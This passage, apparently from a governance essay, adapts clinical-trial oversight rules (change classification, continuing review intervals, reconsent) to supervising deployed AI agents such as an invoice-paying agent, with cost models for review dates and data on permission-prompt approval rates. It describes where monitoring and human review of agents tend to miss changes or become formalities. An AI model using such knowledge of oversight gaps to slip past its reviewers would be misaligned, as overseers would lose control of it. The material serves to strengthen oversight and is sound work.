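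The reviewer also needs to see the earlier changes. A UK sponsor applying for a substantial modification must outline in its cover letter the minor changes it has already made, even unrelated ones. The MHRA also expects the sponsor to consider whether substantial modifications have altered the original approval so much that the result is a new trial. Each request to change the invoice agent could likewise list everything that has changed since the grant, and the reviewer could ask whether the manager would still recognise it as the agent originally approved.

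A limit on the number of changes gives people a reason to combine several into one request. The MHRA addresses this by giving automatic approval to an application with several changes only if all of them qualify for it. The company can apply the same principle by giving a combined request the outcome its most serious part requires, and by counting each part towards the limit.

### When the person who wants the change classifies it

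The sorting rule depends on someone applying it honestly. A UK sponsor decides for itself whether a modification is substantial, and at the invoice company the engineer would probably do the sorting. Engineers know their own changes best, but they also want those changes to go ahead. Choosing the lighter category can save weeks. According to figures Joshi obtained for the year to March 2020, approval took an average of 48 days for a substantial amendment and one day for a non-substantial one.

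Joshi's sample included only two amendments that a regulator had asked the researchers to resubmit in the other category. The true number of misclassified amendments could be higher, because this counts only the mistakes that a regulator noticed. Drug trial sponsors currently don't have to send changes they classify as minor to the regulator or the ethics committee, so neither may see a change that was wrongly classified as minor.

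Software can do some of the sorting. The HRA has a tool that categorises each modification from the details the sponsor enters, which makes the results more consistent, but they are only as accurate as those details. An agent's settings are easier to check because software can read them directly. If an edit affects a payment limit, a credential or the logging, the company could automatically send it to the finance manager, however the engineer categorised it. Changes to the wording of instructions still need a person's judgement, so the engineer could propose a category, and the quick reviewer could make it stricter but not lighter.

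The company should also spot-check the changes that engineers classified as "record only". Suppose they logged 60 of these in six months and should have sent six of them for review. If someone independent carefully reads a random 20, the chance of finding at least one of the six is about 92%. If one turns up, the company should review it properly and then check the other 40.

Spot checks are much better at finding a repeated mistake than a single serious one. If only one of the 60 changes was in the wrong category, a sample of 20 would miss it two times out of three. That is why changes to the most dangerous settings should go to the finance manager automatically.

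## Choosing how long an approval lasts

Sorting changes only works for changes that somebody reports. If the clerk who checks 50 of the invoice agent's payments each week gets busy and starts checking 10, nobody has proposed a change, so no reviewer will consider the drop. If the approval has an end date, someone has to review the agent anyway.

### Why ethics boards also review on a date

HHS advises that approving an amendment to a study does not postpone the next continuing review, because reviewing an amendment does not count as reviewing the whole study. A board can know many parts of a study well without having asked whether its combined risks remain reasonable.

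A board needs some information that protocol amendments don't provide. Another research group may find that a drug is more toxic than expected, or a better treatment may become available. Either would weaken the case for asking people to take part, even though the protocol stays the same. Recruitment may also fall so far behind the plan that the study will probably never answer its question.

Likewise, when AISI published its findings on Mythos 5, every company using that model had a new reason to reconsider its agents' approvals, although nothing in its own systems had changed. The number of invoices an agent handles is also worth checking, much as a board checks recruitment. If it falls from 200 a week to 50, staff may be handling the difficult invoices themselves, which would make the agent's error rate look better than it should.

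HHS advises boards to begin a continuing review by presuming that the study, as previously approved, still meets the criteria, and then to look for new information that would change that judgement. This saves the board from repeating the first review every year, but a mistake in that review can go uncorrected for a long time. If the finance manager missed in March that the 300 test invoices included no credit notes, a reviewer who looks only for new information will probably miss it too.

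The presumption is also reasonable only if the study is still the one the board approved. HHS tells boards to check the investigator's report against the protocol. If the two seem to differ, the board should postpone its decision or renew for a short period, such as a month, while it asks for an explanation. For an agent, the reviewer should confirm that the model, harness and task match the grant before presuming that the March evidence still holds.

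### How boards set the interval

Where the Common Rule requires continuing review, the board must set intervals that suit the degree of risk and are no longer than a year. HHS suggests considering how serious and how uncertain the risks are, how vulnerable the participants are, whether the treatment is new, how fast the study will recruit, and the investigators' experience and past compliance. An experienced team with a familiar treatment might get approval for a year, while a team testing a new treatment on very sick patients might get four months.

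A board can also limit an approval by the number of participants. HHS gives the example of a high-risk trial that must return to the board after six months or after enrolling five people, whichever comes first. This is a good rule to copy for agents, because a company's exposure depends on how much the agent does as well as how long it runs.

The board can also change the interval. If the risks have grown by the first annual review but the study still meets the criteria, the board might renew the approval and review the study again in six months.

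If a board leaves its review until the last day, the approval can expire while the board waits for documents. When a board reviews a study within the 30 days before its approval expires, HHS lets it keep the same expiry date each year, so an early review doesn't shorten the next approval period. But HHS warns investigators against sending their documents too early, because the study may have progressed by the time the board reads them.

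### Studies that no longer need a yearly review

Until the 2018 revision of the Common Rule took general effect on 21 January 2019, even low-risk studies needed continuing review every year. If only data analysis remained, the investigator could send the board one sentence saying that the analysis was following the protocol and there were no problems. The chair could then approve another year without further deliberation.

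The revised rule ended routine continuing review for these studies and for research eligible for review by a single board member, which generally means research with no more than minimal risk. A board can still require continuing review, but Michigan State University's *Elimination of Continuing Review* notes that it must document that decision. Researchers must still get changes approved and report problems, so these studies lost their scheduled reviews but kept those prompted by a change or a problem.

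The FDA did not make the same change to its own rules, which cover research on the products it regulates, such as drugs and medical devices. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2019) reported that the agency would still require continuing review, so a federally funded drug study could need it under the FDA's rules but not under the other set. In 2022, the agency proposed letting boards drop it in certain circumstances. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects and Institutional Review Boards* (2022) explains that this would let boards concentrate on riskier research. The agency estimated that the whole proposal, which also covered consent forms, would save about $43 million a year.

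The FDA still planned to issue a final rule in September 2025 (Eglovitch, *FDA's latest regulatory agenda pulls LDT rule*, 2025), but it had not done so by April 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)*, 2026). A final rule did not appear imminent, since it was also absent from the government's list of rules awaiting White House review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, whose newest entries date from 21 October 2026.

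HHS may loosen the Common Rule further by exempting more low-risk research and allowing more flexible review of trivial protocol changes, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*.

Companies should be cautious about relying on events alone to trigger a review, even for a low-risk agent, because a model's supplier isn't required to report changes to them the way an investigator is. An agent that only drafts replies for a person to send should still have a review date, though the date could reasonably be distant.

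### What happened at Veterans Affairs hospitals

Tsan (2025), in *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*, examined what followed the 2018 revision at 107 to 109 research sites run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Each year, compliance officers there audit about a third of the active protocols and normally all the consent forms. The table shows results for the first year of the study, the last full audit year before the revision took effect, and the final year.

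| Measure | 2016 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited protocols that needed continuing review | 3,162 of 3,801 (83.2%) | 3,035 of 3,564 (85.2%) | 1,501 of 3,201 (46.9%) |
| Serious, unexpected harms related to the research, per 100 audited protocols | 0.39 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| Required consent missing | 29 of 89,024 (0.03%) | 85 of 82,849 (0.10%) | 84 of 71,724 (0.12%) |
| Protocols on which work continued during a lapse | 0 of 3,162 | 3 of 3,035 | 2 of 1,501 |

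The revision clearly reduced the number of reviews. Serious harms showed no statistically significant trend over the nine years. Cases of missing consent and of work done while approval had lapsed both increased.

Tsan published two versions of the paper with the same data. In the first, from January 2025, Tsan concluded that the revision "impaired" the protection of participants. In the March version, Tsan softened this to "appeared to impair", but still stated in the discussion that the revision caused the increase in missing consent and was largely responsible for the increase in work during a lapse. Tsan recognises that COVID-19 disrupted research between 2020 and 2022, but blames the revision mainly because the problems continued afterwards.

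The data don't support that conclusion. Most of the increase in missing consent happened before the revision took effect, since the rate had already reached 0.10% in 2018. It peaked at 0.39% in 2021, during the pandemic, and fell to 0.06% the following year. A few careless research teams could also account for many of the missing forms, because one study can enrol hundreds of people.

There were too few cases of work during a lapse to draw firm conclusions. If the true rate had been the same in 2016 and 2024, both cases would have fallen in 2024 about 10% of the time. Combining more years gives 3 cases in 9,291 protocols from 2016 to 2018, and 9 in 9,759 from 2020 to 2024. If the rate had stayed the same across those periods, at least nine of the twelve cases would have fallen in the later one about 9% of the time. Tsan's test for a trend across all nine years is statistically significant,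 but it doesn't identify the cause.

The mix of studies in that comparison also changed. The later figures cover only studies that still needed continuing review, since the others could no longer have a lapse in it. The studies that remained were probably riskier and more complicated on average, so the rate could have risen even if no research team had behaved differently.

The revision applied at all the sites, so there was also no control group. Besides reducing continuing review, it changed consent forms and introduced a single board for studies at several sites, so any harm it caused might have come from those changes instead. A better comparison would separate the studies that lost their yearly review from those that kept it, and follow both over the same years.

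For the same reasons, the study can't show that ending yearly reviews was safe. Serious harms averaged 0.61 per 100 audited protocols in the three years before the transition and 0.56 in the five years after it. But without the unusually bad year of 2018, the earlier average would be 0.38. The protocols that no longer had yearly reviews were also mostly low-risk, so they would have had few serious harms either way.

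### Dates and triggers in federal computer security

US federal agencies have also had to decide how long to trust computer systems that keep changing. Before an agency uses one, a senior official must accept the risk of running it and sign an authorization to operate. For many years, federal policy required agencies to reauthorize each system at least every three years, so an authorization could depend on an assessment that was almost three years old.

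The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's security guidance, describes an alternative called ongoing authorization. After the first authorization, an agency monitors its system continuously, and the official uses the results to decide whether the risk is still acceptable. Events such as a significant change to the system, a new threat or a rise in the number of security weaknesses prompt the official to look again.

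Under NIST's framework, ongoing authorization has time-driven triggers as well as event-driven ones, and the agency chooses how often the official reviews the system. An agency without adequate monitoring should keep a fixed end date. For AI agents, it likewise makes sense for a company to show that its monitoring catches changes before it allows a longer time between reviews.

One of NIST's triggers is the arrival of a new authorizing official, who has to decide whether to accept the risk their predecessor accepted, even though the system hasn't changed. If the invoice company's finance manager leaves, the new manager should likewise read the agent's grant and either confirm or change it.

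### Why renewing a token is not a review

An agent's credentials usually expire much sooner than its approval, and people can easily confuse the two dates. Suppose the invoice agent's mailbox token lasts one hour and the harness renews it automatically. Between 1 March and 31 August, the harness will get a new token more than 4,000 times. Each time, the server checks that the application's credentials are valid, but not whether the model has changed or whether the clerk still reads 50 payments a week.

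A short token lifetime is still useful because a stolen token soon stops working. It can also help enforce a review date if the server checks the company's record of grants before each renewal. The agent would then lose access to the mailbox within an hour of the grant's expiry. The company would need to decide separately what else should stop at that point.

The two periods therefore need different lengths. The token's lifetime should depend on how long the company could tolerate misuse of a stolen token, which might be minutes or hours, and the review date on how long it could tolerate an unnoticed change. Shortening the token's lifetime from a day to an hour does not bring the next review closer.

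### How long a change goes unnoticed

A simple model shows how dates and triggers work together. Suppose the company reviews the agent every T months, and a material change is equally likely to happen at any time between two reviews. If each review finds every change, a change waits on average half the interval:

average wait = T/2

Now suppose event triggers, such as an automatic comparison of the running model with the grant, catch a share d of the changes immediately. Those changes don't wait at all, and the others wait for the next review:

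average wait = (1 − d) × T/2

With a yearly review and no triggers, the average wait is 6 months. Adding triggers that catch 80% of changes reduces it to 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 months. To get the same average with scheduled reviews alone, the company would have to review the agent every 2.4 months, or five times a year. For most companies, an automatic check of the model's name will be cheaper than four extra reviews.

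The average waits are equal, but the longest waits differ. With reviews every 2.4 months, no change waits longer than that. With a yearly review and triggers, four in five changes are reviewed immediately, but the fifth waits 6 months on average and could wait almost a year. This difference matters if the triggers tend to miss the worst changes. Software can easily detect a new model, but it is poor at detecting that a person has stopped checking, so the changes left for the yearly review may well be those that weaken oversight.

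The model also assumes that every review finds what is there, and superficial annual reviews often won't. If each review has a chance r of finding a given change, independent of the other reviews, a change that the triggers miss waits on average:

T × (1/r − 1/2)

When r is 1, the average wait is T/2, as before. When r is one half, it is 1.5T, so with yearly reviews it rises from 6 months to 18. A company whose reviews find only half of the changes would need to hold them three times as often to make up for it, and improving the reviews would usually cost less.

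Another omission is that some changes have no starting date. An agent's memory can build up over hundreds of tasks, and nobody could name the day it became a problem. Changes may also cluster soon after approval, as they do in clinical trials, which is a reason to make the first interval shorter than later ones.

### The invoice agent's next review date

To choose an interval, the company also needs to consider costs. Suppose the invoice agent undergoes five material changes a year and the triggers catch four of them. The fifth causes one extra wrong payment a week, and each wrong payment costs $500 on average after the company recovers what it can. That comes to about $2,200 a month until someone finds the cause. If each review takes $2,000 of staff time, the yearly cost of reviews and undetected errors is:

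24,000/T + 1,100T

The first term is the cost of 12/T reviews a year. The second is the cost of one missed change that lasts T/2 months. Their sum is lowest when T is the square root of 24,000/1,100, or about 4.7 months. The table compares this result with that of a company that has no triggers, so all five changes wait for the next review.

| Time between reviews | Yearly cost with triggers | Yearly cost with dates alone |
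|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $25,100 | $29,500 |
| 3 months | $11,300 | $24,500 |
| 6 months | $10,600 | $37,000 |
| 12 months | $15,200 | $68,000 |

The March grant's six-month limit was therefore sensible for a company with good triggers, but too long for one without them. The figures leave out the cost of the triggers and the risk of a rare, very large loss. All the inputs are guesses, but the best interval is not very sensitive to them. If a missed change cost four times as much, the best interval would only halve, to about 2.3 months.

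The finance manager has to issue a new grant in July anyway, because the supplier is retiring the old model on 31 July. Three months would be a good first interval, since the company has never used the new model on real payments and problems are most likely to appear early. By the figures above, reviewing every three months costs only $700 a year more than reviewing every six. If the new grant starts on 20 July, the manager could set the first review for 20 October and move to six-month reviews if it goes well.

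The grant should also have a volume limit, such as 3,000 payments. At 200 a week, the agent would make about 2,600 payments by 20 October, so it would reach the date limit first. If the weekly volume doubled, the agent would reach 3,000 in seven and a half weeks, and the review would take place in September.

Approving a change before the review date should not postpone the review. If a reviewer accepts reworded instructions in September, the October review still goes ahead. It also goes ahead if the manager raises the payment limit after looking only at larger invoices, even though the higher limit requires a new grant. The manager should set a later date only after reassessing the whole agent.

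The October review will also give the company its first evidence of how well the triggers work. The reviewer can count the material changes that set off a trigger and those that only the reviewer found. If four out of five set off a trigger, the best estimate of d is 80%, but with so few changes the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The estimate will be too high if both the triggers and the reviewer missed a change. The manager should therefore collect results from several reviews before relying on the triggers enough to extend the interval to a year.

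## When the people who agreed must be asked again

At the October review, the finance manager can decide whether the company should keep running the invoice agent, but that doesn't settle whether the people whose mail it reads still agree to its reading it. Suppose the grant of 20 July also covers the finance director's mailbox, because some suppliers write to the director personally, and the director agreed to this after a short conversation. A later change might need the manager's approval, the director's agreement, both or neither.

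Raising the payment limit to $5,000 needs a new grant but doesn't affect the director's privacy. If the agent starts storing passages from the director's email to recognise suppliers better, it may make fewer wrong payments. A reviewer looking only at payments would see an improvement, but the director never agreed to the storage.

Ethics boards also make two separate decisions when a study changes. They decide whether the changed study is acceptable, and then whether the people already in it need to hear about the change or agree again.

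### What US rules require

The Common Rule doesn't mention reconsent. The closest provision is in its consent section, which the US government publishes in an unofficial online copy, eCFR's *General requirements for informed consent*. Where appropriate, researchers must tell participants at the start that they will pass on significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue. Read literally, this only requires researchers to make a promise. *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020), advice to HHS from SACHRP, its committee on research protections, also treats keeping that promise as a duty. But the committee distinguishes giving people new information from asking them to review and confirm their consent, and leaves review boards to choose the method.

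International guidelines that the committee quotes are stricter. They require researchers to renew each participant's consent after a substantive change in a study's conditions or procedures, or when new information could affect the participant's willingness to continue.

New information can matter even if the study stays the same. HHS's examples include a data breach and the approval of a new drug for the same condition. Likewise, people who had let an agent running on Mythos 5 act for them had a good claim to be told about AISI's findings.

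### How long an agreement stays valid

The ethicists Wendler and Rackoff argued that a person's first consent stays valid, however much time passes, unless there is a material change in the protocol or in the person's health or circumstances.

*Maintaining Informed Consent Validity during Lengthy Research Protocols* accepts the argument but adds that forgetting can itself be a material change. Research participants may leave at any time, but they can't use that right if they have forgotten it or forgotten that they are in a study. A tenant who forgets the terms of a lease, by contrast, is still bound by it. The paper proposes periodically checking whether participants in riskier studies remember the essentials, and explaining them again if they don't.

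Someone who once clicked "always allow" is more like the participant than the tenant, because they can withdraw the permission. But they can do that only if they remember giving it. Occasionally showing them a list of the permissions an agent holds would help them remember, without requiring them to decide anything again.

### Four possible responses to a change

When new information emerges during a study, researchers can say nothing, notify participants, ask them to confirm that they will continue, or repeat the whole consent process. *Communicating New Information to Currently Enrolled Research Subjects* (2026), a guide for boards at the US National Institutes of Health, reproduces SACHRP's scheme for choosing among these options. The table shows what current participants receive when the information is not urgent.

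| Stage of the study | Minor change | Significant change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still recruiting | Conversation, noted in the record | Information sheet to sign | Full consent form |
| Recruitment over, treatment continuing | Conversation, noted in the record | Information sheet to sign | Information sheet to sign |
| Treatment over | Conversation, noted in the record | Conversation, noted in the record | Conversation, noted in the record |

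A minor change probably would not affect anyone's willingness to take part, a significant one might, and a major one probably would. If the news is urgent, researchers talk to participants first and collect any signatures afterwards. Some changes don't even need a conversation, such as SACHRP's example of raising the upper age limit for new recruits from 60 to 70.

The scheme requires only a conversation with people whose treatment is over, presumably because they have little left to refuse. It makes an exception for treatments that never really end, such as implants. An agent's memory of someone's email is like an implant in this way, because the agent can keep using the memory after losing access to the mailbox.

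People are usually asked again because of a new risk, purpose or procedure, but a change in the person can also be a reason. When a child in a study turns 18, the parents' permission no longer applies. Under US guidance quoted in the University of Pittsburgh's *When is Reconsent Necessary?*, researchers who are still interacting with the new adult should seek that person's own consent, unless the review board waives it. These people can be hard to find, and *A Tale of Two Capacities* warns that requiring reconsent can drastically reduce the number who stay in the study. It mentions a proposal to notify new adults and let them opt out instead.

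A mailbox can also pass to a new person. If a new finance director takes over, the old director's agreement doesn't show whether the successor accepts the agent.

### What happens when researchers ask

*Respecting Autonomy Over Time* (Wallace, Gourna and colleagues, 2015) reviewed policy and evidence on asking people to consent again in long-running studies and biobanks, which store samples and data for later research. Most people who were asked to consent again did so.

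| Study | Reason for asking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK study of ageing | The first consent had not explained the uses of samples and data well enough | 197 of 224 agreed (88%) |
| UK prostate cancer project, one site | Widening research from cancer to disease in general | 269 of 313 agreed (86%) |
| US Adult Changes in Thought study | Sharing data through a federal database | 1,159 of 1,340 agreed (86%); 152 declined |
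| MONICA, an international heart study | Genetic research on stored blood | 93% agreed to academic research, 91% to commercial |
| HUNT 2, a Norwegian health study | Adding genetic research | 1,185 of 61,426 withdrew (1.9%) |

The HUNT 2 figure counts only people who withdrew, so the other 98% may include many who never read the letter.

These results give opponents of frequent reconsent a reasonable case. Finding people and asking them again is expensive, and those who stay may differ from those who leave, which can bias the research. The US study lost 14% of its participants in one round. At that rate, 64% would remain after three rounds. Being asked can also worry people about a harmless change, or confuse them. Wallace and colleagues cite participants who did not understand why researchers were asking, because they thought they had already agreed.

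But 152 people in the US study said no, and their data would have gone into the federal database against their wishes if the researchers had assumed agreement. In the same study, 90% of participants thought it important that researchers had asked, 40% did not accept an opt-out as a substitute, and 67% did not accept notice alone. People can also value being asked while finding the process wasteful. In a survey of cancer patients who had given tissue, 58% called reconsent a waste of time and money and 51.7% said being asked would make them feel respected and involved, so at least 9.7% held both views.

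Wallace and colleagues found too few comparable studies for a systematic analysis, and they excluded cases in which a trial drug turned out to be less safe than expected. Their figures mostly concern the use of data and samples. People might be less willing to let an agent send messages or money in their name.

In *A qualitative study of participants' views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank* (2017), Dixon-Woods, Kocman and colleagues interviewed 24 volunteers from a Scottish biobank about eight possible changes to an imaginary heart disease biobank. To decide whether they would want to be asked again, the volunteers considered whether a change went beyond what they had signed up for, and whether it could harm them or discredit the research. Seventeen worried about the risks of checking the data against police records, but only four worried about the risks of a study of diet and school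 achievement. The volunteers disagreed about every scenario, so no list of topics would have predicted who wanted to be asked.

These volunteers saw reconsent as a way to renew a cooperative bargain with the researchers. Some did not object to a company using the data but still wanted to be asked separately, because the first agreement had ruled companies out.

The sample probably under-represents people who refuse. The researchers invited 37 people who had refused an earlier request from the real biobank to send data and samples abroad, but all 13 interviewees who remembered that request said they had agreed to it. The other 11 didn't remember it, which suggests that people can forget even a formal request.

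Most of the volunteers wanted to choose from a menu at the start and be asked again only about changes the menu didn't cover. An assistant's setup screen could work the same way. A user might accept newer models in advance but ask the provider to check with them before using their stored email for anything new.

### Keeping track of who agreed to what

A provider can apply such choices only if it knows which version each person agreed to. *Stress Biology, Vaginal Microbiome Dynamics, and Diagnostic Outcomes* (Tossas, Owens and colleagues, 2026), a plan for a study of women with abnormal cervical screening results, includes a useful table of the protocol's versions. For each version, it gives the date, the main changes, the stage the study had reached and whether anyone had to consent again.

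Nobody had to be asked again in this case, because the first participant enrolled after the board approved the seventh version in March 2026. If women had enrolled earlier, SACHRP would not have expected researchers to tell them that version 2 raised the target from 180 participants to 270. But researchers would have had to tell them about the blood collection added in version 4, and they could have refused it. The board will consider reconsent for any future amendment that alters risk, burden, payment or the scope of what participants have authorised.

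Wong and Hsu (2026), in *Ethical oversight of AI-driven paediatric trials*, propose rules for studies in which the AI changes. Researchers would ask for consent again if they updated, retrained or replaced a model in a way that meaningfully altered risks, decision-making or the use of data. They would also ask again before using data in ways the first consent did not cover. If monitoring found that the model worked less well for some groups of children, the affected families would hear about it and could withdraw.

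Under the proposal, the board and the families decide separately. Any change to the model that the board had not approved in advance would stop enrolment and go to the full board, which would then consider whether to ask the families for consent again.

This is a proposal, and nobody has tested whether it protects children better. Wong and Hsu illustrate it with a Taiwanese trial of an AI speech-therapy app for 100 children aged 3 to 7. The review found badly completed consent forms and inconsistent screening, so the example does not show how the rule for changed models would work. The rule also depends heavily on the word "meaningfully", because almost any new model reaches its decisions somewhat differently. A trial could make the rule more precise by running the old and new models on the same children's recordings and asking families again if the recommended therapy changed for more than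 a stated share of the children.

### When an assistant gets a new model

Suppose a shop owner agreed in January to let an AI assistant read her email and send routine replies, and the provider replaces the assistant's model in June. Whether the provider has to ask her again depends partly on what it told her. If it explained that models would change while the assistant's powers and its use of her data stayed the same, she agreed to a range of future models. The provider then only has to notify her of the new one, as long as it has checked that those limits still hold. If it told her that the assistant would never give refunds and the new version can, it has to ask her again. If it never mentioned replacements, it should ask her the first time it replaces the model and explain how it will handle later replacements.

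The provider would find it convenient to treat her silence as consent, and research ethics sometimes allows this. SACHRP accepts that a participant who keeps attending visits after hearing new information may be showing continued consent. *Evaluation of the Clinical Utility of Circulating Tumor DNA*, a cancer study protocol, allows new uses of samples unless a properly informed participant objects.

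In both cases the person has to receive the information first. A participant also has to act to attend a clinic, whereas the assistant can answer email all night without its owner doing anything, so the fact that it is still running is no evidence that she agrees. The provider can reasonably continue on the basis of silence if the notice reached her and the assistant's risks, powers and use of her data are unchanged. Otherwise, the provider should keep any new power switched off until she answers. If the model itself creates the new risk, the provider should not use that model on her account without her agreement.

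Refusing a new model is harder when the old one is about to be withdrawn. Under the Common Rule, participants can stop at any time without penalty and without losing benefits they are otherwise entitled to. One of the Scottish volunteers said, "I must know that I am free to stop." But the rule doesn't require researchers to continue the old version of a study for anyone who prefers it. A provider likewise doesn't have to run an old model forever, but the owner must be able to turn the assistant off and keep her account, her messages and the ordinary service.

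Even without a penalty, the owner may find it hard to stop. If she has let a part-time helper go since January, she can't easily return to answering everything herself. The provider should therefore tell her at the start that models get retired, pass on the retirement date as soon as it knows it, and offer an option between accepting and refusing the new model, such as having it draft replies for her to send.

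### People who never agreed

The shop's customers never agreed to an assistant reading their messages, and the owner can't agree for them. Zhang and Xu use an economic model to explain why the customers' interests may get too little attention. Some of the harm from an agent falls on people outside the arrangement, so the agent's provider gets only part of the benefit of preventing it and tends to spend too little on safety. Zhang and Xu propose protecting an agent's access to online services only if the agent meets conditions such as keeping auditable records and using as little data as possible.

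The Common Rule's conditions for waiving consent are a useful checklist for deciding whether people must be asked again. The research must involve no more than minimal risk. It must be impracticable to do the research without the waiver and, if it uses information that identifies people, without that information. The waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare, and researchers should inform them afterwards where appropriate.

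The shop can't ask every customer before opening an email, so asking in advance is impracticable, but keeping customers' details out of the assistant's long-term memory may only be inconvenient. Researchers and ethics committees disagree about the same distinction. According to *Points of contention*, they argue over whether the cost of asking people again makes it impracticable, and committees consider the public benefit only after they accept that asking again is impracticable.

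The owner should therefore limit what the assistant reads and keeps, tell customers when the assistant is writing to them, and give them a person to contact about mistakes. If a customer asks that the assistant not handle their messages, she should respect that. Similarly, under the Common Rule, a board can't waive consent for storing and reusing someone's identifiable data if that person has already refused a broad request to allow it.

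### What to tell the finance director

Before the finance director agrees, the manager should explain that the agent can read the whole mailbox, including messages about pay and legal disputes, and that confidential text could end up in a payment reference. The director also needs to know what the agent stores, whether the model's supplier keeps the text, and how to stop the access.

The table shows what the director should hear about later changes.

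| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Spelling corrections, or a higher payment limit | None |
| New model with the same access and storage, which has passed a confidentiality test | Notice a week ahead; silence is enough |
| The director starts negotiating a takeover, so the mailbox becomes more sensitive | Ask the director to confirm; pause access until then |
| The agent will store passages from email, or send replies from the director's address | Explain the change in full and ask; the new power stays off until the director agrees |
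| Confidential text appears in a payment reference | Pause access, tell the director the same day, and ask before restarting |
| A new director takes over | Start again with a full explanation; no access until the new director agrees |

A new model needs its own confidentiality test because the 600 invoices reveal nothing about how it handles other email. An engineer could put 100 invented confidential messages in a copy of the mailbox and check whether any of their contents reach a payment reference. If none do, the true rate for messages like these is probably below 3%. The director may consider that too high for takeover plans, so the notice should include the result:

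"On Monday the invoice agent moves to a newer model. It can still read your whole mailbox and still stores only supplier invoices. In a test with 100 confidential messages, it put nothing from them into a payment reference. If you want the access stopped, you can call me, and your suppliers can send their invoices to the accounts mailbox instead."

If nobody has run the test, the company doesn't know whether the risk to the director has changed, so it should ask for agreement before switching.

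A finance director can easily say no to a manager, but a junior clerk asked for access to their mailbox might not feel able to, even if the message offered the same choice. The company could avoid most of this problem by automatically forwarding emails from suppliers on file to the accounts mailbox and giving the agent no access to anyone's personal mailbox. This would also protect employees who write to the director about their pay, who would not have been asked for consent.

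## Why renewals become a formality, and what makes them find problems

The invoice agent's October review is useful only if the reviewer finds what has gone wrong since July. Ethics boards have renewed approvals for decades, and their record shows how a compulsory review can become a formality.

### Annual reviews in the last 15 minutes

In *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), the HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that boards' continuing reviews, which covered annual reports, amendments and reports of harm, were often "hurried and superficial". Its staff spoke to representatives of about 75 boards, visited six at large academic medical centres, sat in on meetings and went along on FDA inspections.

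At one two-and-a-half-hour meeting, the board approved several annual reviews in the last 15 minutes, relying on work that one member and the staff had done beforehand. The inspectors wrote that this was not at all uncommon. At the centres they visited, a meeting of that length covered an average of 18 new studies, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments and 21 reports of harm. If a board divided its time equally among these items, each would get about 100 seconds, and annual reviews aren't listed.

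An official at one board counted 53 reports of harm across its last two meetings, none of which had led to a change. Perhaps none called for one, so this doesn't prove that the board was careless. But the reports seldom included the number of patients in the trial, so even careful members usually could not tell whether a side effect was rare or common.

The inspectors blamed workload first. The number of new studies at the centres they visited had risen by an average of 42% in five years, and board members were volunteers whose hospitals wanted them to see patients. Many members also thought annual review was a waste of time unless a study was already in obvious trouble, and some regarded it as a job for the staff. One member said, "we are not watchdogs," and trust between boards and researchers also made probing questions awkward.

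Boards rarely visited studies, so they depended on the investigator's account. In an earlier inquiry, the same office had found a medical device implanted in three times the approved number of people, and a project that continued for six weeks after its board had suspended it. A board that relies only on the investigator's account will miss such violations unless the investigator reports them.

In 1995 the federal office for research protection told boards that continuing review must be "substantive and meaningful". According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, boards responded by paying more attention to annual reviews, but mostly to the procedural requirements. If a company tells its managers to take renewals seriously, they may well sign them more promptly without examining them much more closely.

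The inspectors did not audit the boards or investigate individual studies, and they said they were not claiming widespread abuse. Their account is also almost 30 years old.

### What has changed since 1998

A survey from the same month was much more favorable to the boards. *Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491* (Bell, Whiton and Connelly, 1998) drew on answers from more than 2,000 researchers, board members and officials, and concluded that the system gave adequate protection at a reasonable cost. Among board chairs, 98% agreed that their board protected participants, compared with 83% of the researchers whose studies it reviewed. The chairs' answers are weak evidence because they were judging their own work.

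The survey's figures on time are more informative because they include preparation, which the inspectors' count of minutes in meetings leaves out. The busiest tenth of boards spent 7.1 hours of staff and members' time on a new study and 1.3 hours on a continuing review. The least busy tenth spent 14.9 and 2.8 hours. Spending less time on a renewal is reasonable if little has changed, so the figures don't show that the reviews were poor. But boards had to spread their effort thinly, across about 116,000 continuing reviews and 105,000 initial ones a year.

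*Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research* covers studies at Northwestern University that closed without enrolling anyone. Full review boards had deferred 23 of the 94 new projects, or 24%, but only 1 of 24 continuing reviews, even though a study that comes up for renewal with no participants has an obvious problem. Some drop was to be expected, because the first review had already corrected many faults and a study without participants has harmed nobody. Boards can also ask hard questions without deferring a study, and this count would not include those questions.

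The federal regulator's letters suggest some improvement. *Common compliance problems* reports that 45% of the 155 institutions cited between 1998 and 2002 had problems with continuing review. *OHRP Compliance Oversight Letters* reports fewer citations of all kinds over the following five years. Either the boards had improved or the regulator was writing fewer letters. Either way, the letters measure compliance with the rules, which a board can achieve without reading closely.

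The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, looked for better evidence and found that nobody had collected it. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that neither HHS's research protection office nor the FDA had assessed how well board reviews protect people. The HHS office aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year, though the country had about 2,300 boards. HHS then took advice and held a public meeting on possible measures, but had not adopted a new one by December 2025. The Veterans Affairs study doesn't fill the gap because it counted reviews and harms but didn't measure how carefully anyone read the files.

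### Why a high approval rate proves little

Data on how people supervise agents are far more plentiful, because software can record every answer to a permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026, which suggests that many users click through by reflex.

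Renewals may have become a formality, but you can't tell from the approval rate. Suppose 1% of an agent's requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses only those and approves 99%. A very poor reviewer, who catches only 14% of the dangerous requests and approves everything else, approves 99.86%. The two rates differ by less than one percentage point, and a few needless refusals would hide even that difference. The approval rate depends mainly on how often the agent asks for something unacceptable.

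The same post reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People clearly engage more with plans, but the 39% doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one. A user may reject a plan because they would rather solve the problem another way, whereas most commands carry out work the user has already asked for.

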